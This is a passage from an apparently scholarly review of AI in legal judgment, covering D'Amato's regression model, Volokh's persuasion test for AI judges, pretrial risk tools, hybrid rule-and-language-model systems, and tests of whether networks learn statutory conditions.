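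This is a strong argument if the forecasts are good for people without lawyers, but in the invented example they are not. The model predicts that all 600 claimants without lawyers will lose, although 180 of them won. If those 180 had believed the forecast and dropped their claims, no judgment would have contradicted it. Eliot mentions a related worry, that judges may choose an outcome because someone has predicted it. An accuracy of 70% across all claimants is therefore weak evidence that a program widens access. Researchers would have to measure how often it discourages people who would have won.

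### D'Amato's computer

D'Amato wrote mainly about the courts. He assumed for the sake of argument that existing law settled even the hardest case, and asked what society would gain and lose if a computer applied it. His computer would give each case a number. The plaintiff wins if the number is above zero and the defendant wins if it is below. A number close to zero means that the precedents are divided.

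Researchers would produce the number by recording the facts of every reported case and coding the result as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. A multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the facts to the results, would then score new cases. Before trial, a lawyer would type in the facts she hoped to prove and then the facts her opponent might prove. If the regression predicted that her client would win on both versions, the opponent would have no reason to continue. If not, both sides would know which facts mattered, and a jury would decide those facts.

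D'Amato anticipated that a computer given every detail of every case might learn shortcuts, such as finding that parties whose names have a certain number of letters tend to win. He therefore wanted trained lawyers to read each opinion in full and enter only the facts that the court had relied on or that other courts had treated as relevant. His support for the view that accurate results are enough is thus qualified. His design is closer to the programs that use legal factors than to a model that picks its own features from raw text, and his argument does not apply to such a model.

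D'Amato would start by having computers decide questions of procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law (which state's law governs a dispute). He thought litigants spend heavily on these questions because the side with the weaker case always gains by dragging them out. He also thought that ordinary people would prefer a cheap and prompt ruling to a right one, and that the worst a computer could do was perpetuate a mistake about procedure. He underestimates the stakes, because a claimant can lose her whole case over a mistake about a filing deadline.

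The main drawback he admits is that precedent would freeze, since each new decision would only reflect the old ones. He answers that a legislature can change the law for the future, whereas a court that changes a rule harms a party who relied on the old one. He also suggests that a higher court could review every case that scores between −0.05 and 0.05. This review would catch cases in which known facts point both ways, but it could miss cases with a new kind of fact. For example, the regression would have no weight for a court website that failed on the last day for filing, so the computer would score that claim like any other late one. If the score were far from zero, nobody would review it.

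### From forecasting a decision to making one

D'Amato's computer is first used to give advice and later settles the law for the parties, which changes what accuracy means. While it only advises, its forecast is accurate if the court decides as predicted. Once courts have to follow the program, its output and their decisions always agree, as Bex and Prakken pointed out, so the agreement is no evidence that the decisions are good.

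Reasons also matter differently to a client and a judge. Eliot repeats a fanciful story about an attorney whose investigators followed a judge to breakfast. On days when the judge eats at McDonald's, he finds for the plaintiff 84% of the time, and on Dunkin' Donuts days he finds for the defendant 90% of the time. The attorney tells the court that, since the judge ate at McDonald's this morning, he must decide for the plaintiff. A client weighing a settlement that morning would pay well for the statistic, but it is useless as an argument to the judge, who wants to know how he should decide.

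Giovanni Tuzet traces the view that rulings depend on what the judge ate for breakfast to Holmes's prediction theory and the pragmatist philosophy behind it. D'Amato (2009), in *Legal Realism Explains Nothing*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Holmes and argues that a deeper understanding of law as prediction might lead judges to make less law.

Judges sometimes predict what another court will do, and Avery's *Predicting, Up and Down* (2022) gives diversity cases and stay cases as examples. In a diversity case, a US federal court hears a dispute between citizens of different states. If the state's highest court has not settled a point of state law, the federal judge has to estimate how it would rule. In a stay case, a judge who is asked to suspend a ruling during an appeal considers whether the appeal is likely to succeed. An accurate program could help both judges in the same way it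 could help a lawyer predict a court's decision. It cannot help a judge in this way when she has to settle the question herself, because there is no other court's answer to predict.

Anyone who wants a program to decide cases therefore needs some measure of quality other than agreement with the courts.

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* proposes a test of a program's judicial opinions, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Ten average judges and a program might each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's. It does not have to beat the best judge, because courts cannot fill every post with someone that good.

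Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the criterion because experts disagree about which results are correct. A reader whom an opinion has persuaded already believes that its result is correct, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask for more. He also thinks that a program able to write persuasive briefs could become a judge with little extra work. For each possible result *r* it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, M(*r*), estimate how persuasive that opinion is, P(M(*r*)), and then choose

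*r** = the result for which P(M(*r*)) is highest

Courts could introduce the program gradually, first having it draft opinions for human judges. If the judges almost never had to revise its drafts, the legal system could promote it and stop checking every one, as a law firm does when it makes an associate a partner. Businesses could try it earlier in arbitration. Volokh expects a program to be free of some human failings, such as favouring a lawyer who is a friend, though he accepts that it might learn other prejudices from its training data. In a Stanford lecture reported by Axios in *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it was hard to see why people should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

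Some critics say that judging requires following rules, and that a program cannot do so because it has no commitment to them and has not grown up among people who live by them. Volokh answers with two imaginary designs. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Volokh would appoint whichever one writes the opinions the panel finds more persuasive, because the panel has then found those opinions more consistent with the rules.

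On sincerity, he concedes that the program's job is to give the most persuasive explanation for a result, "not to write a true account of why the result was reached". He argues that human judges often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did. They react first and then look for an explanation that will convince others. This is plausible for witnesses and discretion, but much less so for filing deadlines. A judge who rejects a claim as ten days late usually knows that the delay was her reason.

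### Whether a persuasive opinion is a correct one

Volokh would test a program's fact-finding on cases in which the truth is known, perhaps because conclusive evidence came to light later, rather than on how persuasive its findings are. He thus accepts that a convincing account of the facts can be false. He does not require known answers for legal questions because he doubts that they always have one right answer. But a claim filed after 100 days has missed a 90-day deadline, whatever a panel thinks of the opinion. Testers could check the program against known answers on such points and keep the panel for open-textured terms, such as "impracticable".

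If the program wrote an eloquent opinion for Ms Hale that dwelt on the employer's silence and never mentioned the filing date, the panel in Volokh's test would probably notice, because a competing opinion on the same case would discuss the deadline. Once the program is in use, there is no competing opinion, and the employer's lawyer has to catch the omission. Human judges overlook things too, but they don't all overlook the same things. A single program serving every court may repeat the same omission in all of them.

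A small test can also miss such a fault. If a program overlooks a decisive rule in one case in twenty, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through ten test cases without doing so. Volokh's figure of ten is only an illustration, and a larger test would be more likely to catch the fault, but experts would have to read many more opinions.

The gap between a program's stated reason and its real process also matters after the decision. If an appeal court rejects the reason a human judge relied on, the judge can decide the next case differently. If a program composed its reason after reaching the result, rejecting that reason corrects one judgment but may not change the program's next output. Tests of faithful explanation can show how often this gap occurs. A persuasive opinion is good evidence that someone could justify the result, but weaker evidence that the program will find the governing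 rule next time.

### What predictive aids have done in criminal courts

The best evidence on judges and predictions comes from research on risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, most of it American, to see how well the tools predict, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges who receive the predictions decide better.

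The tools predict moderately well. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen person who reoffends a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

Comparisons of predictive tools with judges have had mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail decisions and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. They estimated that crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, who seem to have been distracted by irrelevant details that the model averaged out. But researchers who studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based score that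 courts already use, found that following its recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made unaided.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that predictive aids have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the control group's. An analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

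Part of the explanation may be how judges depart from the advice. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm by using information it lacked, while others did worse, for example by jailing defendants with out-of-state addresses, which predict little. A supporter of AI judges could reply that judges who do worse lose the benefit of a good tool and that courts should let the program decide. The simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues support that reply for their model, but the results for the Public Safety Assessment count against it.

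Neither result transfers easily to programs that predict rulings. Researchers can count rearrests and missed court dates, so they can tell when a judge and a tool were both wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

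## The view that rules and learned models should share the work

Many researchers who build legal software favour hybrid systems that use written rules for inference and a learned model for the parts that require reading. The idea is older than language models, and *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) traces it to Split-Up, a 1995 system for Australian family law that combined rules with neural networks. The networks learned from past judgments and could not explain their conclusions, so a separate component supplied the arguments.

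### The case for dividing the labour

A hybrid system uses a language model to read documents such as witness statements, which a rule-based system cannot interpret. It then uses rules to apply the statute, because nothing forces a language model's answer to respect every statutory condition. The rules apply every condition every time, and a lawyer can read them. When a result is wrong, the lawyer can also look for the element that was decided wrongly, which is not possible when a system gives only a predicted outcome.

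This division of work also partly answers Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, because it can limit correlations to findings of fact. The written rules supply the legal steps that Bex and Prakken wanted a predictor to show.

Written rules keep track of which condition applies, which is a stronger argument for using them than the claim, made by some advocates, that language models get the arithmetic of statutes wrong. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) gave late-2025 models, including GPT-5.2, calculations under four commercial contracts and classified their mistakes. The models made less than one arithmetic error each on average. In 71% of the errors, the model tied the calculation to the wrong condition, for example by charging the Tier A rate for a Tier B shipment.

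### Hude's easy and hard cases

Lee (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law*, summarises a proposal that Zarja Hude made in a 2025 paper on international tax law. Hude builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges have discretion when the rules do not settle a case. In the proposal, a logic engine decides the easy cases, where a straightforward rule applies, and learned models handle the hard cases by simulating a judge's limited discretion.

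Somebody has to separate the easy cases from the hard ones first, and this can be as difficult as deciding them. For the claimant whose deadline passed while the court's website was down, a logic engine that received only the deadline and the filing date would treat the case as easy and reject the claim. The case is hard only because the website failure might make timely filing "impracticable", and a person has to think of that exception to see the difficulty.

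Hude's proposal also gives learned models the cases where reasons matter most. Bench-Capon argued that a lawyer in such a case must say why a court should prefer one rule to another, and he thought learned models could not do this. A supporter of Hude could reply that the written rules still limit what the model may conclude and that a judge can review its answer. This reply works if the judge does more than approve the model's answer.

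Most systems that researchers have built instead divide the work by legal element, using a rule for the 90 days and a language model or a person for "impracticable". Nobody has to label the whole case in advance, but whoever writes the rules must decide which elements have open texture.

### Legal rules added to a neural network

In some hybrid systems, the rules only influence a learned model, which still makes the prediction. *Judgment Prediction via Injecting Legal Knowledge into Neural Networks* (Gan, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to Chinese disputes over private loans. Its neural network receives the facts and the lender's claims, and predicts whether the court will support, partly support or reject each claim.

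They added three rules. One concerns a cap on interest, which Chinese courts set at four times the market rate for one-year loans:

IF the claim is for interest AND the rate exceeds the cap THEN NOT support

Another rule counts against claims for overdue interest when the parties did not agree on a rate and the claimed start date is wrong. The third rule covers court fees, which the losing side pays, so a claim for fees should succeed if the lender's other claims succeed.

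A rule of this form is either true or false, whereas a neural network learns by small adjustments to numbers. Gan and colleagues therefore give each condition a value *x* between 0 and 1 and combine two conditions as

Γ(*X*₁ AND *X*₂) = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The result is 1 if both conditions certainly hold and 0 if either certainly fails. The network's probabilities *y* then change to

*y*′ = softmax(*y* + ρΓ(*X*))

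where ρ is the weight that the researchers give the rule, and softmax turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. If the rule's conclusion contains NOT, as the interest rule does, the adjustment lowers the score instead.

Suppose a lender claims 3% interest a month, which is over the cap, and the network gives "support" a probability of 80%. With invented numbers, the rule has this effect:

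| Outcome | Network alone | With the rule, ρ = 0.3 | With the rule, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 80% | 43% | 27% |
| Partly support | 15% | 30% | 38% |
| Reject | 5% | 27% | 35% |

With the smaller weight, the model still predicts that the court will enforce an illegal rate. The method makes unlawful predictions less likely but does not rule them out. It also depends on correct values for the conditions. Gan and colleagues extracted these from the text with hand-made heuristics because their dataset did not label them.

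They compared the model with other neural networks on 11,987 test claims and judged it effective. Courts had fully supported 74% of these claims and rejected only 7%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model respects the interest cap.

### Rules that a language model drafts and revises

In *RLJP*, a language model writes the rules itself. For each outcome, such as a particular charge under a particular article, it receives three past cases with that outcome. It lists what the cases have in common under headings such as the offender's conduct, the consequences and the state of mind, then turns the list into a logical rule. A rule for robbery, for instance, might require that the offender took property and used force.

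The system then tests each rule on cases that are easy to confuse. A text-similarity program finds cases whose facts resemble those of the target outcome but which ended differently, such as thefts that look like robberies. The language model uses the rule to answer multiple-choice questions about these cases, and the rule's score is the share of correct answers. The model reviews its right and wrong answers, notes which parts of the rule to keep and which to change, and writes a new version. Each round starts from the best-scoring version so far. The process ends when a rule reaches a set score or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

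To predict a judgment, a small learned model called BERT first picks the ten most likely outcomes. The language model then checks the facts against the rule for each outcome. The method doesn't use a solver, so the language model may misapply its own rules.

The researchers tested the system on two Chinese datasets, CAIL2018 and CJO22. They report that it beat the next best system by an average of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy and 15.0 in macro-F1. They also removed parts of the system in turn, with these accuracies on CAIL2018:

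| Version | Article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.3% | 96.0% | 54.7% |
| Rules without revision | 85.9% | 83.1% | 39.7% |
| No rules | 18.9% | 82.4% | 28.1% |
| No shortlist from BERT | 37.3% | 45.6% | 17.5% |

For charges, the first drafts of the rules added less than one point, and revising them added about 13. The shortlist from BERT contributed far more than the rules did, so an ordinary learned model accounts for much of the success on charges. When the language model revised the latest version of each rule instead of the best one, accuracy on prison terms fell to 20.8%, well below that of the unrevised rules. The researchers attribute such losses to rules that fitted a few cases too closely.

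*RLJP* reports inconsistent results for articles of law. In its comparison with other systems, its accuracy is 88.1%, below the 91.1% of an earlier system, D-LADAN. On the longest 5% of CAIL2018 cases, the system predicted 91.7% of charges correctly, compared with 40.9% for PLJP, an earlier method. On the longest cases in CJO22, however, its macro-F1 for articles was 47.6, compared with 58.9 for PLJP.

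Rules drawn from three cases can include incidental details of those cases, especially since time and place are among the headings. But a lawyer can inspect such a rule, unlike the weights of a neural network, and remove any condition that has no basis in the statute.

### A drink-driving case from police file to fine

Other hybrid systems leave the final inference to a program or solver, and the language model only supplies its inputs. Lee has designed such a system for Korean drink-driving cases but has not yet built or tested it. The design is a useful illustration because drink-driving law consists mostly of thresholds and counts. In minor cases, Korean prosecutors can request a fine on the documents alone, without a trial, and the 2026 sentencing guidelines set the range.

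A language model first extracts the relevant facts from the police file. In Lee's sample record, the driver's blood alcohol level is 0.12, and the model has noted an aggravating factor, "high risk to public traffic safety". For this factor, it cites page 2 of the incident report, which records that the car hit the median barrier.

The prosecutor then compares each entry with the highlighted passage in the file. Every entry starts as unconfirmed, and only confirmed entries go on to Z3, a widely used solver.

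The alcohol level determines the type of offence. A level from 0.03 to just under 0.08 is Type 2, from 0.08 to just under 0.20 is Type 3, and above 0.20 is Type 4. At 0.12, the driver has committed a Type 3 offence.

Next, the program counts the aggravating and mitigating factors. The case is "aggravated" if there are more aggravating factors and "mitigated" if there are more mitigating ones. In a tie, factors about the act outweigh factors about the offender. If those are tied too, the case is "basic". Repairing the damage counts as a factor about the act.

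Before setting a fine, the program checks whether the guidelines call for prison. For Type 3, they do if the driver has three or more similar convictions in the past five years, or if the case is aggravated and the aggravating factors outnumber the mitigating ones by at least two. Otherwise the program looks up the fine, which is 5 to 8 million won for a basic Type 3 case.

The result for this driver depends on what the prosecutor confirms:

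| Confirmed besides the alcohol level of 0.12 | Aggravating | Mitigating | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Basic | Fine of 5 to 8 million won |
| The crash | 1 | 0 | Aggravated | Fine from the aggravated range |
| The crash, and the driver's repair of the damage | 1 | 1 | Basic | Fine of 5 to 8 million won |
| The crash and another aggravating factor | 2 | 0 | Aggravated | Prison |
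| Three convictions in five years | 0 | 0 | Basic | Prison |

Lee does not state the amount of the aggravated range. Before calculating any fine, the solver checks the confirmed facts for contradictions and sends the case back to the prosecutor if it finds any. Once the solver has produced the range, a language model drafts the indictment, with an instruction to copy the fine unchanged.

Lee writes that the fine range is "guaranteed to be free of hallucination", but the guarantee covers only the calculation. If the breathalyser log says 0.21 and the language model records 0.12, the solver correctly derives a Type 3 offence from the false number and finds no contradiction, so the prosecutor has to notice the error. The sample record flags the crash for confirmation but not the alcohol level.

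Confirmation also catches invented facts better than missing ones. If the language model overlooks a third conviction, the prosecutor has no entry to reject. She would find the omission only by reading the file, which the design is supposed to make unnecessary.

The solver would also miss some mistakes in the rules. The program raises the maximum fine by half when aggravating factors outnumber mitigating ones by two or more. But a Type 3 driver who meets that condition already goes to prison, so the increase never takes effect. A check for contradictions does not reveal this mistake because an unused step contradicts nothing.

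### L4M and the solver as a filter

In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) built and tested L4M, a system for Chinese criminal law. Language models first translate each article of the criminal code into logical formulas. For a new case, one language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence, and each extracts the facts and articles that help its side. A third model translates their output into statements for the solver Z3, which checks whether the facts meet the conditions of each article. A final language model writes the verdict.

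One of their examples is Gong Qiang, who sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution model's argument cited his record as a repeat offender, and the defence model's stressed his confession. The solver checked the penalties for drug trafficking from the most to the least severe. It excluded the tiers for large and medium quantities and the tier for small quantities with serious circumstances, which left a term of up to three years. The rules did not determine the exact sentence within that range. The system's final sentence was two years, while the real court had imposed one year and two months.

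If the statements contradict each other, Z3 identifies the smallest set that conflicts, and the system prompts the responsible language model to revise it, up to three times. Revision ends when the statements are consistent, but consistent statements can still be false, and a language model could remove a contradiction by changing a correct fact.

The researchers sampled cases from a set of 11,200 and compared L4M with seven language-model baselines. They scored its choice of general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders and confessions, separately from its choice of the specific provisions that define crimes. They also measured how far the predicted sentence was from the real one.

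| System | F1, general provisions | F1, specific provisions | Sentencing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4M | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 months |
| L4M without the solver | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months |
| L4M without the defence model | 0.30 | 0.63 | 20.0 months |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.18 | 0.70 | 24.7 months |
| Claude 4 Sonnet alone | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 months |

Without the solver, L4M did worse than GPT-4o alone on every measure, so the other language models in the system did not help on their own. The solver improved the results mainly by discarding provisions whose conditions the facts did not meet. Even so, an F1 of 0.35 on general provisions is low.

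Chen and colleagues say that L4M surpasses the other models, but Claude 4 Sonnet predicted sentences closer to the real ones unless the researchers supplied the correct provisions. With those provisions, L4M had the smallest error, 12.1 months. The researchers also inserted facts that should change the applicable law, such as an offender's surrender. L4M identified 56.3% of the provisions affected, compared with 55.9% for the language model DeepSeek V3. The solver hardly helped on this test, probably because it cannot use a fact that the language model has not extracted.

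Lee describes a related method by Zhaozuo Liu and colleagues (2026), who translate both the facts and the elements of the offence into queries for Z3. Details that correspond to no element drop out, so Holmes's white hat would not affect the result. Lee reports high accuracy on the elements but gives no figures, so the method cannot be compared with L4M.

### Rulemapping and its tree of yes-or-no questions

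Lawyers can also write the rules themselves and leave only small questions to a language model. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) tests this on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. Rulemapping is a commercial method in which lawyers draw a statute as a tree. Von Cossel works for the company behind it and for a research institute.

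In simplified form, the tree for the first variant of the offence is

offence = attack AND likely to disturb the public peace AND protected target

where an attack is either incitement to hatred or a call for violence, and the target may be an ethnic or religious group, a section of the population or one of its members. A language model answers yes or no to each question at the tips of the tree, using a short summary of the case law on that element. The program combines the answers.

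One social media post called for the extermination of "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. The post is a call for violence, and Germans are a protected group under the section. But they are the majority in Germany, and according to a legal commentary, a threat against them does not disturb the public peace in the required sense. These conditions must all be met, so the post is not an offence under this section.

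The test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. Six language models classified them in three ways: within the tree, with one long prompt that contained the same statutory material and described the logic in words, and with a bare instruction. The results for the tree and the long prompt were:

| Language model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
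|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The tree raised precision for every model. With the long prompt, most models flagged almost all the illegal posts, but they also flagged many that were merely offensive, as well as Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. The long prompt contained the same law, so the gain comes from separating the questions and combining the answers by a fixed rule.

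The abstract claims a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89 "across diverse LLMs", but only three of the six models reached those figures. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts when used in the tree. Joining required elements with AND makes such failures likely. If a model recognises each of three elements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

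The 868 posts exclude 132 on which the annotators disagreed, and those are probably among the hardest. Von Cossel also used 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, of which nine were illegal. GPT-4o found eight of the nine with five false alarms when used within the tree, and all nine with 22 false alarms when given the long prompt. Nine posts are too few to rank the models, but the difference in false alarms is consistent with the larger test. A legal researcher needed about eight hours to build and refine the tree for this one provision.

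### Ten Dutch insolvency cases

Boven and colleagues chose a more open-textured provision. Under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, the administrator of a bankrupt estate can undo a transaction that harmed the creditors. Suppose a director sells himself the company car months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company. The administrator must show that the transaction was voluntary and harmed the creditors, and that the debtor knew or should have known of the harm. If the other party gave something in return, that party must also have known or had reason to know of it. For certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless someone disproves it.

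A programmer and legal experts wrote the rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for statutes. One language-model routine extracts the dates and other plain facts. Three more decide whether the act was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors and who knew of the harm, and each can retrieve similar judgments from a collection of 846. The Catala program then works out the verdict.

The researchers tested the whole system on only ten cases. It got six or seven verdicts right, depending on the language model and how many past judgments the model consulted. Seven right out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The researchers did not test a language model without the rules, so the result does not show whether the rules helped. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting judgments, so they were harder than average. Administrators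 settle routine cases by letter, which leaves no public record.

The scores for the separate elements are more informative than the verdicts. F1 was 0.82 to 0.89 for voluntariness and 0.75 to 0.86 for harm to creditors, but only 0.10 to 0.25 for knowledge. Consulting past judgments made no clear difference to the scores, though it gave the models real precedents to cite. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited the same precedent and reached opposite conclusions about harm to creditors. This is a problem for Hude's proposal, because Article 42 is the kind of law it would leave to learned models.

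### Valid inference from a wrong fact

One of the ten cases shows how the work of the rules differs from that of the language models. The transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The language model Mistral wrote in its explanation that the transaction fell within the final year before the bankruptcy, so the law presumed knowledge. The Catala program compared the dates, so it correctly did not apply the presumption. But all three language models had also concluded that the debtor's knowledge was unproven. From that input the program derived that the transaction must stand, whereas the court had decided the opposite.

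The court treated the debtor's knowledge as established because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently. Boven and colleagues note that this procedural point was hard to infer from the facts given to the models. The program therefore handled the dates correctly but still reached the wrong verdict. Mistral's mistaken explanation about the presumption also remained in the output, because nothing in the system corrects a language model's explanation when the rules reject it.

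This limit applies to every solver. A solver guarantees

IF the facts AND the rules are true THEN the conclusion is true

It does not guarantee that the facts or the rules are correct, so it cannot detect a misreading such as the wrong filing date in Ms Hale's case.

### Withholding an answer when two readings disagree

To catch such errors, *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model extract the facts from the source in two separate passes. A solver derives an answer from each set of facts, and if the two answers differ, the system gives none.

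The design also restricts what the model may record as a fact. It could record that Ms Hale filed on 9 June but not that her claim is admissible, because only a rule may produce that conclusion. Otherwise the model could insert the answer among the facts, and the solver would repeat it.

A second reading helps if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Suppose a model misreads the decisive fact in 10% of cases, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the system answers only when both readings agree. If the errors in the two readings are independent, both are right in 81% of cases, they disagree in 18%, and both are wrong in 1%. The system then answers 82% of the questions and gets 98.8% of those right. But if confusing passages mislead the model in the same way both times, the readings always agree, so the system answers every question and gets 10% wrong.

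Li and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on 240 legal questions that require two to four steps of reasoning. Some questions leave out a middle step, so the conclusion does not follow.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 84.6% |
| Language model with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% |
| One reading and a solver | 98.8% |
| Two readings and a solver, with abstention | 97.1% |

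Almost all of the gain came from the solver. With two readings, the system answered 233 questions without a mistake and withheld seven answers, which count as errors in the table. With one reading, it made two mistakes and left one question unanswered. The second reading prevented two mistakes but left six more questions unanswered and required more computing. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as a missing one, which is probably true for a litigant who would lose her claim over a wrong answer.

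The advantage depended on the language model. With DeepSeek or Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the full system scored 7.9 points below the better of that model's unaided and rule-assisted results. Li and colleagues found that these two models tended to make the same mistake with and without the rules.

On ContractNLI, a public test of what contracts imply, the system with DeepSeek answered 79.9% of the questions and got 88.7% of those right. If unanswered questions count as errors, its score was 70.9%, while DeepSeek alone scored 79.9%. When the researchers gave the unanswered questions to DeepSeek alone, the combined score rose to 83.3%.

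A language model also checked the extracted facts against the contract after the two readings had agreed. For DeepSeek, this check removed 63 of 252 wrong answers but also 51 right ones. For a model called Seed, it removed 14 right answers and eight of 128 wrong ones. The check can fail in the same way as the readings because the checking model may misinterpret the same sentence.

A court has to decide every case, so a person would have to decide those on which the system abstains. In Hude's proposal, by contrast, learned models take the hard cases. Abstention also marks some of the cases where the system's answer is unreliable, which Bex and Prakken's hypothetical predictor did not do. It does not mark cases that the model misreads the same way twice.

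### Translating a contract once

Sójka and Kowalczyk, who work for the company that sells their system, use a language model to translate a contract into a program once, and legal engineers check the result. For each later invoice or delivery, a small language model selects the relevant clause and passes the facts to the program, which calculates the answer. The company has used the system for more than a year on over 150 commercial agreements.

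The researchers compared the system with three families of language models that received the whole contract each time. The test used 400 artificial events under four real contracts, and separately written code supplied the correct answers. The system got 99.5% right, compared with 82.8% for the best rival, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. Most of the difference came from a transport contract with 76 possible combinations of conditions and prices, on which the system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%. On an energy contract with a single formula, GPT-5.2 matched or nearly matched the system. The system also used about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as GPT-5.2.

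Both of its errors came from the small language model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. The contracts contained no terms like "reasonable care", which the system cannot yet handle, so the test covers only provisions that suit written rules.

Translating a contract once also means that if a language model misreads a clause during the translation, every later transaction under that clause is wrong until somebody corrects the program, whereas a model that misreads one invoice gets only that invoice wrong. Sójka and Kowalczyk therefore recommend that a person review the translation before a high-value contract goes into use.

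## Whether prediction models rely on legal grounds

Researchers have to infer a learned model's legal grounds from its answers, because it has no written rules that a lawyer could check for, say, a 90-day deadline. They can do this most reliably when they have invented the law themselves, since they then know what every answer should depend on.

### An invented benefit with six conditions

In 1993 Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant has to meet all six conditions:

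1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

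He generated 2,400 imaginary applicants, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant items of data to each record. Small neural networks trained on these records classified about 99% of new applicants correctly. Yet they had not properly learned the first and last conditions for eligibility.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They also explain how a network can score 99% without applying part of the law. The ineligible applicants failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, so a network can reject a man of 40 who has £8,000 in the bank and has paid no contributions without checking pension age. Checking four of the six conditions was enough to classify 98.95% of the applicants correctly.

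Steging and colleagues built separate test sets to check whether a network had learned particular conditions. In the age-gender set, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so the right answer depends only on age and gender. A 40-year-old man in this set, for example, would fail only the age rule. A network that has not learned the rule has no other basis for rejecting him, so it approves him. The patient-distance set isolates the sixth condition in the same way.

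The table shows the average accuracy of the simplest network over 50 repetitions. In the "one failure" training sets, each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary applicants | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary applicants | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 applicants, one failure | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
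| 50,000 applicants, one failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the applicants in the patient-distance test are eligible, so a program that approved everybody would also score 50%. In the age-gender test, a program that rejected everybody would score 57.5%, which is better than the network in the first row. Twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. Changing the kind of data largely fixed the problem, but generating the new data required knowing the six conditions.

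A harder test can also hide a mistake, as Bench-Capon's original networks show. They were trained on data in which each ineligible applicant failed only one condition, and they classified about 98% of new applicants of this kind correctly. But they put pension age at about 45 for women and 50 for men, about 15 years too low. This lowered their accuracy by only about two percentage points, because one test applicant in twelve was included to fail the age rule, and only about a quarter of those had ages within that 15-year gap.

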